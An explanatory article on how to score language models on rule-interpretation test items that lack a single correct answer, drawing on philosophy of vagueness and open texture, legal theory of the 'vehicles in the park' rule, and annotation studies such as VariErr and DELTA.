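# Scoring rule-interpretation items that have no single correct answer

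## Rules, vague boundaries and cases nobody foresaw

A rule-interpretation item is a test question about whether a written rule covers a given case. The answer is a verdict, such as "violated" or "not violated". Evaluators use these items to find out how large language models interpret rules. Many items have an obvious verdict, so an evaluator can mark a model's answer right or wrong. On contested items, competent and informed readers give different verdicts, so the evaluator has no single correct answer to mark against and needs another way to score the model.

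AI developers care about this because they write down how they want their models to behave, train the models on those documents, and often use a second model, a judge model, to decide whether an answer broke one of the rules. It matters to lawyers too. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) reports that judges have begun to consider putting hard interpretive questions to chatbots, on the theory that a model trained on huge amounts of ordinary usage should know what ordinary words mean. It gives an item based on a real insurance dispute. A contractor has insurance for claims that arise from his "landscaping" work. He installs an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard, the daughter hurts herself on it, and the family sues him and wins. Does the insurance cover him, yes or no? In the experiments it summarises, the leading models are less affected by how the prompt is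 framed than smaller models are, and their answers correlate to some extent with human judgments, but they still give some implausible answers when they have to choose between yes and no.

An evaluator needs a standard to call an answer implausible, and human readers do not supply a single standard on a contested item. Suppose an evaluator gives two items to 30 competent readers. In the first, the rule is "No large dogs in the park" and the case is a 25 kg dog. In the second, the rule is "No vehicles in the park" and the case is a self-driving delivery robot, a motorised box on wheels that carries parcels with nobody on board. On each item, 18 readers answer "violated" and 12 answer "not violated". These shares, 60% and 40%, are the item's human distribution, which machine-learning researchers also call a soft label. The two items have the same human distribution but are hard for different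 reasons. Philosophers call the difficulty in the dog item vagueness and the difficulty in the robot item open texture.

### Vagueness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Large", for example, has borderline cases in a line of dogs that runs from 5 kg to 60 kg in steps of 100 grams. The 5 kg dog is clearly not large and the 60 kg dog clearly is, but nobody can point to two neighbours in the line and say that the first is not large and the second is.

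The line of dogs is a version of an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. Three statements all look true:

1. A 5 kg dog is not large.
2. If a dog is not large, then a dog 100 grams heavier is not large either.
3. A 60 kg dog is large.

They cannot all be true, because applying the second statement 550 times, starting from the 5 kg dog, leads to the conclusion that a 60 kg dog is not large. The second statement is the obvious one to reject, but in ordinary logic, rejecting it means accepting that somewhere in the line an extra 100 grams turns a dog that is not large into a large one, and nothing in how people use the word "large" shows where.

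Further investigation does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two sorts of borderline case. Some are borderline only relative to a method. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can work out his body mass index, which may settle the question. Others are absolute, meaning that no method of inquiry would settle them, such as whether a man 1.8 metres in height is tall. The dog in the invented item is an absolute case, because the reader already knows that it weighs 25 kg, and weighing it again to the gram would not help show whether 25 kg counts as large. Information about the rule might help. If the sign meant "large for a spaniel", the reader would know which dogs to compare it with, although some spaniels would then be borderline too.

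Disagreement over vague words follows a regular pattern. Égré's encyclopedia article *Vagueness* (2026) treats a word like "tall" as meaning "taller than t", where t is a threshold that the word leaves open. People set such thresholds differently. For instance, a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old do not draw the line for "old" in the same place. If the thresholds for "tall" follow a bell curve, the chance that someone counts as tall rises with height along a smooth S-shaped curve. Égré traces the idea to the mathematician Émile Borel, who wrote in 1907 that questions about whether words like "heap" apply are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer".

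The same model works for the invented dog item. Write w for the dog's weight, μ for the average threshold and σ for the spread (the standard deviation) of the thresholds. The share of readers who call the dog large is then

share = Φ((w − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. Assume a spread of 5 kg. For 60% of readers to call a 25 kg dog large, the average threshold must be about 23.7 kg. The curve then predicts that about 7 readers in 30 would call a 20 kg dog large, and about 27 in 30 would call a 30 kg dog large. These numbers are as invented as the item, but they show what sort of thing a split of 18 to 12 can be: one point on a curve, with the neighbouring points more or less where one would expect them.

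### Open texture

The delivery robot does not sit on any such curve. Its kind of difficulty is called open texture, a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in his paper "Verifiability" (1945). According to Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies. Nothing speakers have said or done so far, including any attempt to define the word, settles the answer for the new object.

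Waismann's own examples are deliberately strange. What looks like a cat grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Is it a cat with extraordinary properties, or a new species? A substance passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new sort of radiation. Is it gold? Speakers have no answer because they have never needed one. Shapiro and Roberts also quote a less fantastic example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. "Mother" was not a vague word, but reproductive technology made it possible for one woman to produce the ovum, another to carry the foetus and a third to bring up the child. Speakers had assumed that these roles go together (adoption and step-parents aside), so the word's established use cannot determine which of the women is the "real" mother.

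The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), which considers a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers an automobile, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. In the penumbra, whoever applies the rule has to make a decision that the facts do not dictate. Hart thought such a decision could still be rational, though the argument for it would not be logically conclusive.

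Hart took up the term "open texture" in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he also explained why more careful drafting would not remove the problem. People who make rules cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so their aims are partly unformed. The park rule's makers have decided that peace and quiet matters more than letting in cars, buses and motorcycles, but not whether it matters more than the pleasure of children with electric toy cars, because that question never came up. When it does, someone has to choose, and the choice makes the rule's aim more definite. The same is true of the invented robot, because a council that wrote its rule with cars in mind has never weighed a quiet park against convenient parcel delivery.

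Hart says that a reader who has to decide such a case asks whether it resembles the plain case "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects. The robot has wheels and a motor and carries a load, as a car does, but it has no driver or passengers. Past cases do not determine which of these features count. Pomona College's course notes *Philosophy of Law* (2020) illustrate this with a court whose earlier vehicle cases all involved things that run on land, have four wheels and can carry a person. If the court took those features as its test, it would ban wheelchairs from the park and let helicopters land there. A reader who gives most weight to carrying a person will let the robot in, while one who gives most weight to motors and wheels will keep it out, even if the two agree about every vehicle they have met before.

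Waismann and Hart used the term "open texture" somewhat differently. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, points out that Waismann was concerned with words under extreme, hypothetical circumstances, whereas Hart meant the uncertain cases that any working rule runs into. Such cases can be foreseeable, as roller skates are. On Bix's reading, Hart was mainly making a policy argument that officials should apply rules in a way that leaves room for judgment when new cases turn up. The delivery robot falls between roller skates and the resurrected cat, because it is an ordinary machine but the author of an older park rule would have had no reason to think about it. Bix also notes, following Hart, that a doubtful case that keeps recurring can become a plain one once people reach a consensus about it. An item about delivery robots may therefore stop being contested once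 every park has them, and an evaluator who reuses it should not assume that an old distribution of human answers still holds.

The cases so far involve words whose application is in doubt. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that readers need more than the word even when its application is clear. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) replied to Hart with the example of a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that some local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller argued that nobody can say whether the rule excludes it without considering what the rule is for. He thought that easy cases only seem to need no such inquiry because an ordinary car would offend against any purpose the rule might have. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, observes that Fuller was challenging Hart's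 account of the core and would have had little quarrel with his account of the penumbra.

The phrasing of a test item matters because "Is the robot a vehicle?" and "Does the robot violate the rule?" are different questions, and a reader can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) found through experiments that readers attend to both a rule's wording and its purpose. A split of 18 to 12 over the robot may therefore contain two disagreements, one about whether the word "vehicle" covers the robot and one about how far the rule's purpose should override its wording.

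### Telling the two apart

Readers of the invented dog case agree that weight is what matters and differ only about how much of it is enough. Two readers who disagree about the 25 kg dog will still agree that if the rule keeps it out, it also keeps out a 30 kg dog. With the robot, readers disagree about which features of a vehicle matter, so they have no shared scale on which to place it. More facts about the robot, such as its speed or noise, may well change some readers' minds, since it could resemble a car in these respects, but those facts will not settle whether speed and noise are the right features to consider.

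More accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, which is how Waismann told the two apart. Shapiro and Roberts illustrate the remedy for vagueness by stipulating that "tall" applies to a man if and only if his height is at least 1.835 metres. In the same way, the park authority could define a large dog as one that weighs 20 kg or more, which would settle the case of every dog in the line. It could also define a vehicle as any motorised device that moves on wheels. That would settle the robot's case, but it would also ban motorised wheelchairs, which presumably nobody wanted, and leave open what to do about a machine that walks on legs and lowers a set of wheels when the path is smooth. A definition can close only the gaps that someone has noticed. Hart warned in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that fixing the meaning of a rule's terms once and for all means settling "in the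 dark" issues that people can only sensibly settle when they arise.

One item can be hard in both ways. If the rule were "No large vehicles in the park" and the robot were the size of a small refrigerator, readers could disagree about "vehicle", about "large", or about both. Even the original robot item is somewhat vague. In Hart's formula, "relevant" concerns which features count, but "sufficiently" is a matter of degree, so two readers who agree on every relevant feature may still differ about how much resemblance is enough.

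Philosophers disagree about how open texture and vagueness are related. Some treat open texture as the possibility of vagueness. On this view, "gold" is not vague in its present use but could become so if someone found a substance that didn't clearly count as gold or as something else. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, a journal article that traces open texture back to Wittgenstein, criticises Waismann for taking this view and for describing vagueness as a fluctuating use of a word. Shapiro and Roberts see no need to decide whether either notion is a kind of the other. Égré makes the two seem even harder to separate, because he counts uncertainty about which features to select and how to weigh them as multidimensional vagueness. His example is "intelligent", a familiar word whose criteria nobody has fixed. By that standard, the robot could also count as a vague case. It differs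 from familiar cases because nobody had needed to decide before whether "vehicle" applied to anything like it.

It is therefore best to treat each label as naming the main source of an item's difficulty. A vague item is hard because the case lies near the blurred boundary of a graded term, and an open-texture item is hard because the case has features that past use of the rule's terms did not settle. The labels are still useful because a yes-or-no question hides this difference. Égré notes that in an image classifier, vagueness can show up as close scores between classes, whereas open texture can show up as a very low probability for even the most probable class, as if the image belonged to no known category. With only two verdicts, the more popular one always gets at least half of the answers, so this second pattern cannot appear, and the dog and the robot both come out at 60 to 40.

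### Why an answer key fails

Evaluators usually score a model by its accuracy against an answer key, and the key is usually the majority verdict when readers disagree. For both invented items, the key would be "violated". This would mark 12 of the 30 readers wrong, although they are competent, know the facts and have not misread the rule. On a test of 100 such items, the average reader would score 60. A model that always gave the majority verdict would score 100, and an evaluator might report that it reads rules better than people do.

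A majority key also discards the size of the majority. The key is "violated" both for the 25 kg dog and for an item on which all 30 readers answer "violated", such as a 60 kg dog. Suppose one model is practically certain of "violated" on both items, while another is practically certain about the 60 kg dog but gives "violated" a probability of 60% for the 25 kg dog. If the evaluator counts only each model's preferred verdict, the two models get identical scores, even though someone who wanted to rely on their readings would need to know about this difference.

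The answer key can also change from one panel to the next, so a model could gain or lose the point without changing its answer. If 60% of all competent readers would say "violated", a fresh panel of 30 would still produce a majority for "not violated" about one time in ten, and a tie about one time in thirteen.

An evaluator cannot defend the answer key by claiming that a right answer exists but readers don't know it, because whoever writes the key doesn't know it either. This holds even if one accepts epistemicism, the controversial view of some philosophers that a vague word like "large" has a sharp boundary but people cannot find out where it lies.

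If Hart is right about the penumbra, a court or other authority that rules on a contested case is choosing between answers that the rule left open. An evaluator who copied the ruling into the answer key would therefore penalize a model for choosing the other answer, even if the model had only the rule and the case and made no mistake. The ruling belongs in the item as part of the rule's history, though the item may then no longer be contested.

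Adding "unclear" to the list of verdicts and making it the key has some merit for the 25 kg dog, but "unclear" has a blurred boundary too, since it could start at 18 kg or at 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a live dispute over whether a competent speaker ever has to call a case borderline, and mentions evidence that a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. A reader who firmly answers "violated" for the 25 kg dog may be one of those speakers, and a key of "unclear" would mark that reader wrong.

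Methods for scoring items with no single correct answer fall into four families. The first compares a model's answers, or the probabilities it gives to each verdict, with the distribution of human answers. The second, perspectivist scoring, measures how well the model predicts the answer of each individual reader or kind of reader. Consistency tests check whether the model's verdict stays the same when only an item's wording or irrelevant context changes. Finally, an evaluator can grade the model's reasons for its verdict against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria.

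## Checking that an item is unsettled, and why

When 18 of 30 readers answer "violated" and 12 answer "not violated", the item may be contested, but the split may have other causes. Some readers may have misread the case or lacked a fact that would have decided it for them. Others may have had no view and picked an answer only because the form required one. Disagreement alone does not make a test item contested. Bryan Garner makes the same argument about ambiguity in legal texts in *Ambiguity in Law*, a column on legal writing.

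Before scoring any model, it therefore makes sense for an evaluator to remove errors, then supply missing facts, and then measure how much of the remaining split comes from readers who cannot decide and how much from readers who have decided differently. These measurements alone don't show what the readers disagree about.

### Errors

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, separated errors from genuine disagreement by asking annotators to judge their own answers again. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and explanations for each item, including their own, with names removed, and marked whether each explanation made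 sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still thought their own explanation made sense.

One item opens by saying that the price of newspaper preprints may be "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". The reader must decide whether this implies that preprints can cost as much as $5, contradicts it, or does neither. Two annotators answered "neither", because the text gives a lowest price but no highest one. Another answered "contradiction", because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5, but rejected this explanation at least a month later. The label "contradiction" was therefore counted as an error, although two of the other three annotators thought the explanation made sense.

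The annotators no longer stood by 221 of their 1,933 explanations (about 11%), and 129 of the 878 different labels on the items were errors. Removing the rejected answers raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Errors explained some of the disagreement but far from all of it, since the average item still had 1.5 labels that someone would defend.

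The same procedure would work for the invented robot item. Each of the 30 readers would write a sentence to justify the verdict and review it a month later. A reader who wrote "the robot's driver should know better" has misread the case, and the evaluator can drop that verdict. But readers can withdraw an answer that wasn't an error. Weber-Genzel's annotators saw each other's explanations, so some of them may have found a colleague persuasive. On a vague item, a reader can also change sides without having made a mistake. Someone who calls the invented 25 kg dog large in March and not large in April is undecided, and deleting the verdict would make the item look more settled than it is. It is better to ask people why they changed their minds, and to remove a verdict only if they misread the rule, the case or the form. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly treats the two rounds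 of VariErr as evidence of how consistent annotators are with themselves as well as with each other.

Asking everyone twice takes a lot of time. Weber-Genzel's annotators each spent about 26 hours on the labels and another 15 on the second round. A rough calculation shows where a second round is most needed. Suppose readers slip independently 11% of the time, a stand-in rate taken from a different task. On a fully settled item, three or more readers out of 30 would then give the wrong verdict about two times in three, while twelve or more would do so less than once in ten thousand. A split of 27 to 3 could easily be three slips, so those three readers should be asked again. Random slips cannot plausibly produce a split of 18 to 12, but a badly worded item could mislead a dozen readers in the same way, and the best way to find out is to read their written explanations.

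VariErr gives a reason not to skip these checks and simply delete the rarest verdicts. Its items came from an older dataset in which 100 crowd workers had labelled each one, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues could rank the labels by how few of those workers had chosen them. Of the 100 least-chosen labels, only 35 were errors, and at least one annotator still stood by each of the other 65.

### Missing facts

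Someone who cannot decide may only need more information. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) presents a procedure for finding items where this is the case. Each reader marks the range of scores they would accept on a scale, instead of choosing one score. A wide range means that the reader is unsure, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity. Narrow ranges in different places mean that the readers disagree. Wide ranges are likely to overlap by chance, so the disagreement score compares the actual overlap with the overlap expected if ranges of the same width were placed at random.

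They tried this on 50 pairs of words, which crowd workers rated for similarity, and on 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which other workers rated for toxicity. Some workers also saw context, which was either an example sentence for each word or the comment that the rated one replied to. Others got guidelines that a separate group had written after discussing its disagreements. On the most ambiguous tenth of the items, context narrowed the ranges by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments. On the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for word pairs and 11% for comments.

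A tenth of 50 items is only five, and each item had about five raters in each condition. Items chosen for their extreme scores also tend to score less extremely when measured again, regardless of what happened in between. But this should have lowered the scores under both treatments, whereas only context significantly reduced ambiguity and only guidelines significantly reduced disagreement. The two problems therefore seem to need different remedies.

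The wrong remedy can do harm. On the word pairs with the most disagreement, guidelines made readers less sure of their ratings, perhaps because the guidelines gave them more to consider. Giving context for every item raised average disagreement by 2% for word pairs and 4% for comments, although neither rise met Chen and Zhang's threshold for statistical significance. Chen and Zhang also simulated the whole procedure, choosing a remedy for each item according to its scores. Average disagreement fell for both word pairs and comments, but again not significantly. The evidence is therefore stronger for the diagnosis than for the procedure as a whole.

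Readers cannot mark a range on a rule-interpretation item with only two verdicts, so an evaluator can instead ask each reader whether any further fact about the rule or the case would decide the matter. If several readers of the invented robot item want to know whether an employee walks beside the robot, the evaluator can add that fact and give the item to new readers. If nearly all of them now agree, the original item was incomplete rather than contested. If they still divide 18 to 12, missing information of that kind did not cause the disagreement. Either way, the revised item is a new one, and the old verdicts do not apply to it.

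Guidelines are less useful for this purpose because they can change the rule. An evaluator who told readers to count any dog over 20 kg as large would end the disagreement about the invented dog, but would no longer be testing how readers understand the existing rule.

### Undecided readers and divided readers

Once errors have been removed and the facts supplied, a split can still arise in two ways. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010) noticed in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity* that lawyers confuse the two. Calling a statute ambiguous may mean that the judge is uncertain what it means, or that ordinary readers would disagree about it, even if each of them is certain.

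Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, express both in a single score called DELTA. Each reader answers two questions about a rule and a case: does the rule permit the case, and does the rule prohibit it? Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. The reader's position is then

x = (prohibits + (1 − permits)) / 2.

A reader who answers that the rule prohibits the case and does not permit it stands at 1, which means "violated". The opposite answers put the reader at 0. Someone who gives the same answer to both questions stands at 0.5. (Dong and colleagues count in the other direction, so that 1 means "permitted", but this makes no difference to the score.)

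Treat x as the probability that the reader would answer "violated" if forced to choose, and write m for the mean of x over all readers. If an evaluator draws two verdicts at random from this group, the chance that they conflict is 2m(1 − m). This is never more than one half, so doubling it gives a score from 0 to 1:

total = 4m(1 − m).

The total is 0 if every reader is at 1, and 1 if the mean is 0.5. Both invented items have a mean of 0.6, so the total for each is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96.

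The total divides exactly into a part within readers and a part between them. The average of x(1 − x) over the readers measures how undecided they are individually, and it equals m minus the average of x². The variance of x measures how far apart they stand, and it equals the average of x² minus m². Adding the two leaves m − m², which is m(1 − m). Multiplying everything by 4 gives

4m(1 − m) = 4 × (average of x(1 − x)) + 4 × (variance of x).

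Here are two ways in which 30 readers could have a mean of 0.6:

| | 24 readers at 0.5 and 6 at 1 | 18 readers at 1 and 12 at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Within readers | 0.80 | 0 |
| Between readers | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Total | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In the left-hand column, the 24 undecided readers each contribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the within-reader part and the other six contribute nothing, so that part is 4 × (24 × 0.25) / 30 = 0.80. The undecided readers are 0.1 below the mean and the other six are 0.4 above it, so the variance is 0.04 and the between-reader part is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. In the right-hand column nobody is undecided, so the whole 0.96 comes from differences between readers.

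A forced choice would hide the indecision. If the 24 undecided readers had to pick a verdict and split evenly, 12 would join the six who are sure, and the result would again be 18 to 12. An evaluator who finds that most readers are undecided has a reason to use response sets, which let a reader mark more than one verdict.

A reader can reach a score of 0.5 without being undecided. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classroom policy that forbids students to use AI for their homework, and a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. The policy does not prohibit this, but it does not exactly permit it either, so a reader may well answer no to both questions. In their test, one policy reads "The university affirms its commitment to truth", and one case is a professor who hangs a flag in support of the police on his office door. A reader is unlikely to be undecided about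 whether that policy prohibits the flag.

Dong and colleagues deliberately count such answers as ambiguity, because a rule that doesn't address a case has failed to determine what follows. This is misleading for an item that asks only whether someone broke the rule. If all 30 readers answered no twice, the total would be 1, the highest possible score, even though none of them thought anyone had broken the rule. An evaluator can avoid this by asking anyone who answers no twice whether the rule is unclear about the case or irrelevant to it.

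The opposite problem is a reader who leans slightly towards "violated" but answers both questions as if there were no doubt, and so lands on 1. One way to check for this is to put the item to the same readers again after a few weeks. If a reader answers "violated" with probability p on each occasion, the chance of two different verdicts is 2p(1 − p). The within-reader part should therefore be about twice the share of readers who switch. If 24 of the 30 readers are equally likely to give either verdict each time, about 12 will switch, and twice that share (40%) is again 0.80. If all 30 have firm views, nobody switches. The estimate will be too low if readers repeat their first answer out of habit because they remember it, and too high if they learn something relevant in the meantime. VariErr's figure of 11% can't be used as this switching rate, because its annotators judged whether an explanation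 made sense, not which label they would now choose.

### What the readers disagree about

Vague items don't always leave readers undecided, and open-texture items don't always divide them. Suppose that each of the 30 readers of the invented dog item has a firm weight limit in mind. The limit is 25 kg or less for 18 of them and higher for the other 12. All of them answer without hesitation, so the item scores 0 within readers and 0.96 between them, although it is still just as vague. The invented robot item, which is open-texture, could leave 24 of its readers torn because they see the force of comparing the robot both to a car and to a parcel trolley. It would then score 0.80 within readers and 0.16 between them.

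The reasons readers write down are more informative. If nearly everyone mentions the dog's weight and they differ only over how much is too much, the item is vague. If some readers of the robot item mention its motor and wheels while others mention that it carries nobody, they disagree about which features matter, which suggests open texture. An evaluator can also vary the dog's weight in small steps to see whether the verdicts follow a curve. This test belongs with the other consistency checks.

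Disagreement over what a rule means sometimes reflects the outcomes readers prefer. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011), in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, gave more than 1,500 law students ambiguous statutes and facts from real cases. One American statute gives a longer sentence to anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug trafficking offence, and the students had to decide whether a defendant who offered to trade his gun for cocaine had "used" it. They first chose the outcome they preferred as a matter of policy, leaving the text aside. Then they tried to interpret the text without regard to their preferences. Their readings tended to match the outcomes they wanted, whether the question was about the text's ordinary meaning or what its drafters intended.

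The influence of preference was weaker when the students had to say how ordinary readers would understand the text. It might seem that an evaluator should always put the question this way, but doing so changes what the answers measure. If 60% of readers think that the invented robot violates the rule, and all 30 readers on a panel know this, then all 30 will correctly report that most people would say "violated". The panel would look unanimous about a contested item. It is safer to ask for the reader's own verdict and then to ask separately whether he or she would like delivery robots in the park. (The law students stated their preferences before they interpreted the text, which may have encouraged them to make the two match.)

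If the 18 readers who answer "violated" nearly all dislike delivery robots and the other 12 nearly all like them, the split probably comes at least partly from those attitudes. Whether that counts against the item is less clear. If Hart is right, someone who applies the park rule to an unforeseen case has to weigh aims that its makers never weighed, and it is hard to see how they could do so without some view of what would be desirable. Readers have less justification for relying on their fondness for dogs when they decide whether a 25 kg dog is large.

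Readers may also differ over method, because two people who consider both a rule's wording and its purpose can combine them differently. Telling everyone to use the same method can help show whether this causes a split. He, Nadeem and colleagues tried this with language models instead of people in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025; a version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026). They took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and turned each into a requirement, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five judge models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then decided whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied.

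He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy. If p is the share of judges who give a verdict, the entropy is

D = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts. It is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when two verdicts are equally common. With five judges, a vote of 4 to 1 gives 0.72 and a vote of 3 to 2 gives 0.97. The latter is a 60-40 split like that of the two invented items, so entropy and the DELTA total of 0.96 are nearly the same there. The difference is that entropy over forced verdicts has no within-reader part. It cannot distinguish judges who are sure of their verdicts from judges who might have answered otherwise on another day.

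For the five rules on which the models disagreed most, He and colleagues compared the models' ordinary verdicts with their verdicts under 12 prescribed strategies adapted from methods courts use to read statutes. One strategy was to read the rule narrowly, by its text, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose. Across 5,000 conversations, entropy was at or near its highest when the models were given no strategy. How much a strategy helped depended on the rule. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule that responses should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

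The same comparison would be informative with human readers. An evaluator could tell one group to judge the invented robot only by the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", and another to judge it only by the rule's purpose. If each group were nearly unanimous but they reached opposite verdicts, the original disagreement would have been about which method to use. If both groups still divided 18 to 12, the readers would also disagree about what the word means and what the rule is for. The instructed verdicts are only for diagnosis, because telling readers how to interpret a rule slightly changes the rule.

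### Whether models can stand in for human readers

Everything so far takes a lot of human time, so sorting items with a panel of models is attractive. At first sight, He and colleagues' results suggest that such a panel would find many unsettled items. On 20 of the 56 rules, the five judge models failed to reach a consensus in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, the one about humanity's benefit and one about recognising a right to equality, the figure was over 85%.

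But "without consensus" here means that at least one of the five models dissented. If a rule is perfectly clear but each model independently misapplies it 13% of the time, all five will be right in only about half of the conversations (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), and the rule will look contested in the other half. He and colleagues chose the panel to represent reasonable interpreters, but they did not separate the models' errors from their disagreements. VariErr did this for its human annotators.

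Some of the disagreement probably comes from applying rules to conversations they have nothing to do with. One rule requires that a response "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and it is unclear whether a soup recipe, which neither encourages nor opposes them, complies. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues used one judge model, instructed in the 12 strategies, to find clearer wordings. When the requirement became only that a response "must not promote or condone" these things, average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027, perhaps largely because irrelevant responses like the recipe clearly comply. Seven people compared the old and new wordings to check that the meaning had not shifted too far, but the study did not compare the models' verdicts on the conversations with those of human readers. Its figures therefore measure how much models disagree with each other, not whether people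 would disagree about the same cases.

Dong and colleagues compared simulated readers with human ones. They wrote 20 university policies on free speech, from platitudes about civility to a ban modelled on the legal test for incitement, and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty people read each policy, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. For the simulated readers, they had one model invent people with a stake in the subject, such as a university administrator and a student activist. A model then answered the two DELTA questions as each of these people would, using a prompt that included a short statement of the person's values and concerns. Across the 20 policies, the rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

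That correlation is better than nothing, but not good enough to justify replacing the human readers. With only 20 policies, a standard approximation puts the true correlation anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.75. Someone sorting individual items also needs to know whether the simulated readers divide on the same cases as people do, and the figure cannot show that because it compares whole policies, each with a score averaged over 20 cases. Adding more simulated readers would not help much, because their ranking was already stable, though only loosely related to the human one. Rankings from a random ten simulated readers on ten cases had an average correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from all 30 readers and 20 cases.

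A simpler method is to show a model the rule and ask it to rate the rule's ambiguity from 1 to 7. This did worse on the university policies, even when the prompt told the model to imagine cases over which people with different views might disagree. Dong and colleagues then built a harder test around the 1999 Australian referendum on becoming a republic. Ten of its policies sounded vague but dealt with features of a proposal that everyone would recognise. The other ten sounded precise but depended on terms that two political camps understood differently. The direct ratings ranked the 20 policies in nearly the reverse of the DELTA order, while the simulated readers correctly ranked the ten vague-sounding policies as the least ambiguous.

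The reversal is a useful warning that a rule can sound vague but be easy to apply, and vice versa. It is weaker evidence for the simulated readers, because Dong and colleagues designed the policies, the cases and the two camps to produce this pattern, and no human readers took part. They acknowledge that someone could equally design a set on which their own method fails.

Models may be more useful for finding errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, the annotators' labels and explanations and asked how likely each explanation was to make sense. Of the 100 labels it rated most doubtful, 46 were errors, compared with 47 for the best method based on the other human annotators' judgments. Over the whole ranking, the human judgments were clearly better, with an average precision of 46.5% against 31.3% for GPT-4 (a random order would score 14.7%). Newer models may have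 closed that gap. Even if they haven't, a model saves time by flagging doubtful explanations, and the evaluator can check these with the readers who wrote them instead of letting the model decide.

A panel of models can also help choose which items to show to people, but the evaluator should not send only the items on which the models disagree. All five judge models that He and colleagues used leaned towards broad readings on average. If human readers are more evenly divided between broad and narrow readings, the models will all agree on some items that people contest. A model is likely to be much too sure of its verdict on these items, so a test that left them out would overstate its performance. The evaluator should therefore also send human readers a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

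## Collecting human judgments to serve as the target

The 60% who answer "violated" in the two invented items depends on who is asked, what question they are asked, and the format in which they answer. Changing any of these could change the percentage, which would change a model's score even if its answers stayed the same. An evaluator therefore has to choose the group, question and format, and how many people to ask, before scoring anything.

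### Whom to ask

An evaluator could ask ordinary readers, lawyers or the people who wrote the rule. Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, found that lawyers judge somewhat differently from ordinary readers, being more inclined to set aside their moral opinion of an act. In a survey experiment at 15 sites in different cultures, people tended to follow a rule's letter rather than its spirit when judging violations. This tendency was much stronger at some sites than at others, because people's moral opinion of an act affected their verdicts more in some cultures.

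If an evaluator mixes such groups, the combined result may describe neither of them. Suppose the 30 readers of the invented robot item are 15 lay people and 15 lawyers, and 6 of the lay people (40%) and 12 of the lawyers (80%) answer "violated". A model that gives "violated" a probability of 60% matches the combined panel exactly, since 18 of the 30 readers gave that answer, but it is 20 percentage points away from each group's share.

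The right group to ask depends on what people will use the model for. The judge who asks a chatbot what "landscaping" ordinarily means wants to know how lay people use the word. A company that wants to predict how courts will read its contracts should ask lawyers. Lawyers may be better at ignoring whether they approve of an act, but this doesn't make their verdict on a contested item correct. Because the effect of moral opinion varies between cultures, the evaluator should also say where the readers live.

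The people who wrote a rule know what they meant, so they seem to have the best claim to set the target. Asking them might help with the invented dog item, because a councillor may remember that the complaints behind the rule were all about German shepherds. It helps much less with the robot item, because the people who wrote an older park rule never considered robots and would be making a new decision, not reporting an old one. There are also usually too few of them for their verdicts to form a useful distribution. An AI developer that writes rules for its own model has more reason to consult the rule writers, because it wants the model to do what they intended. But it can put their decision into the rule and test the model on the amended version.

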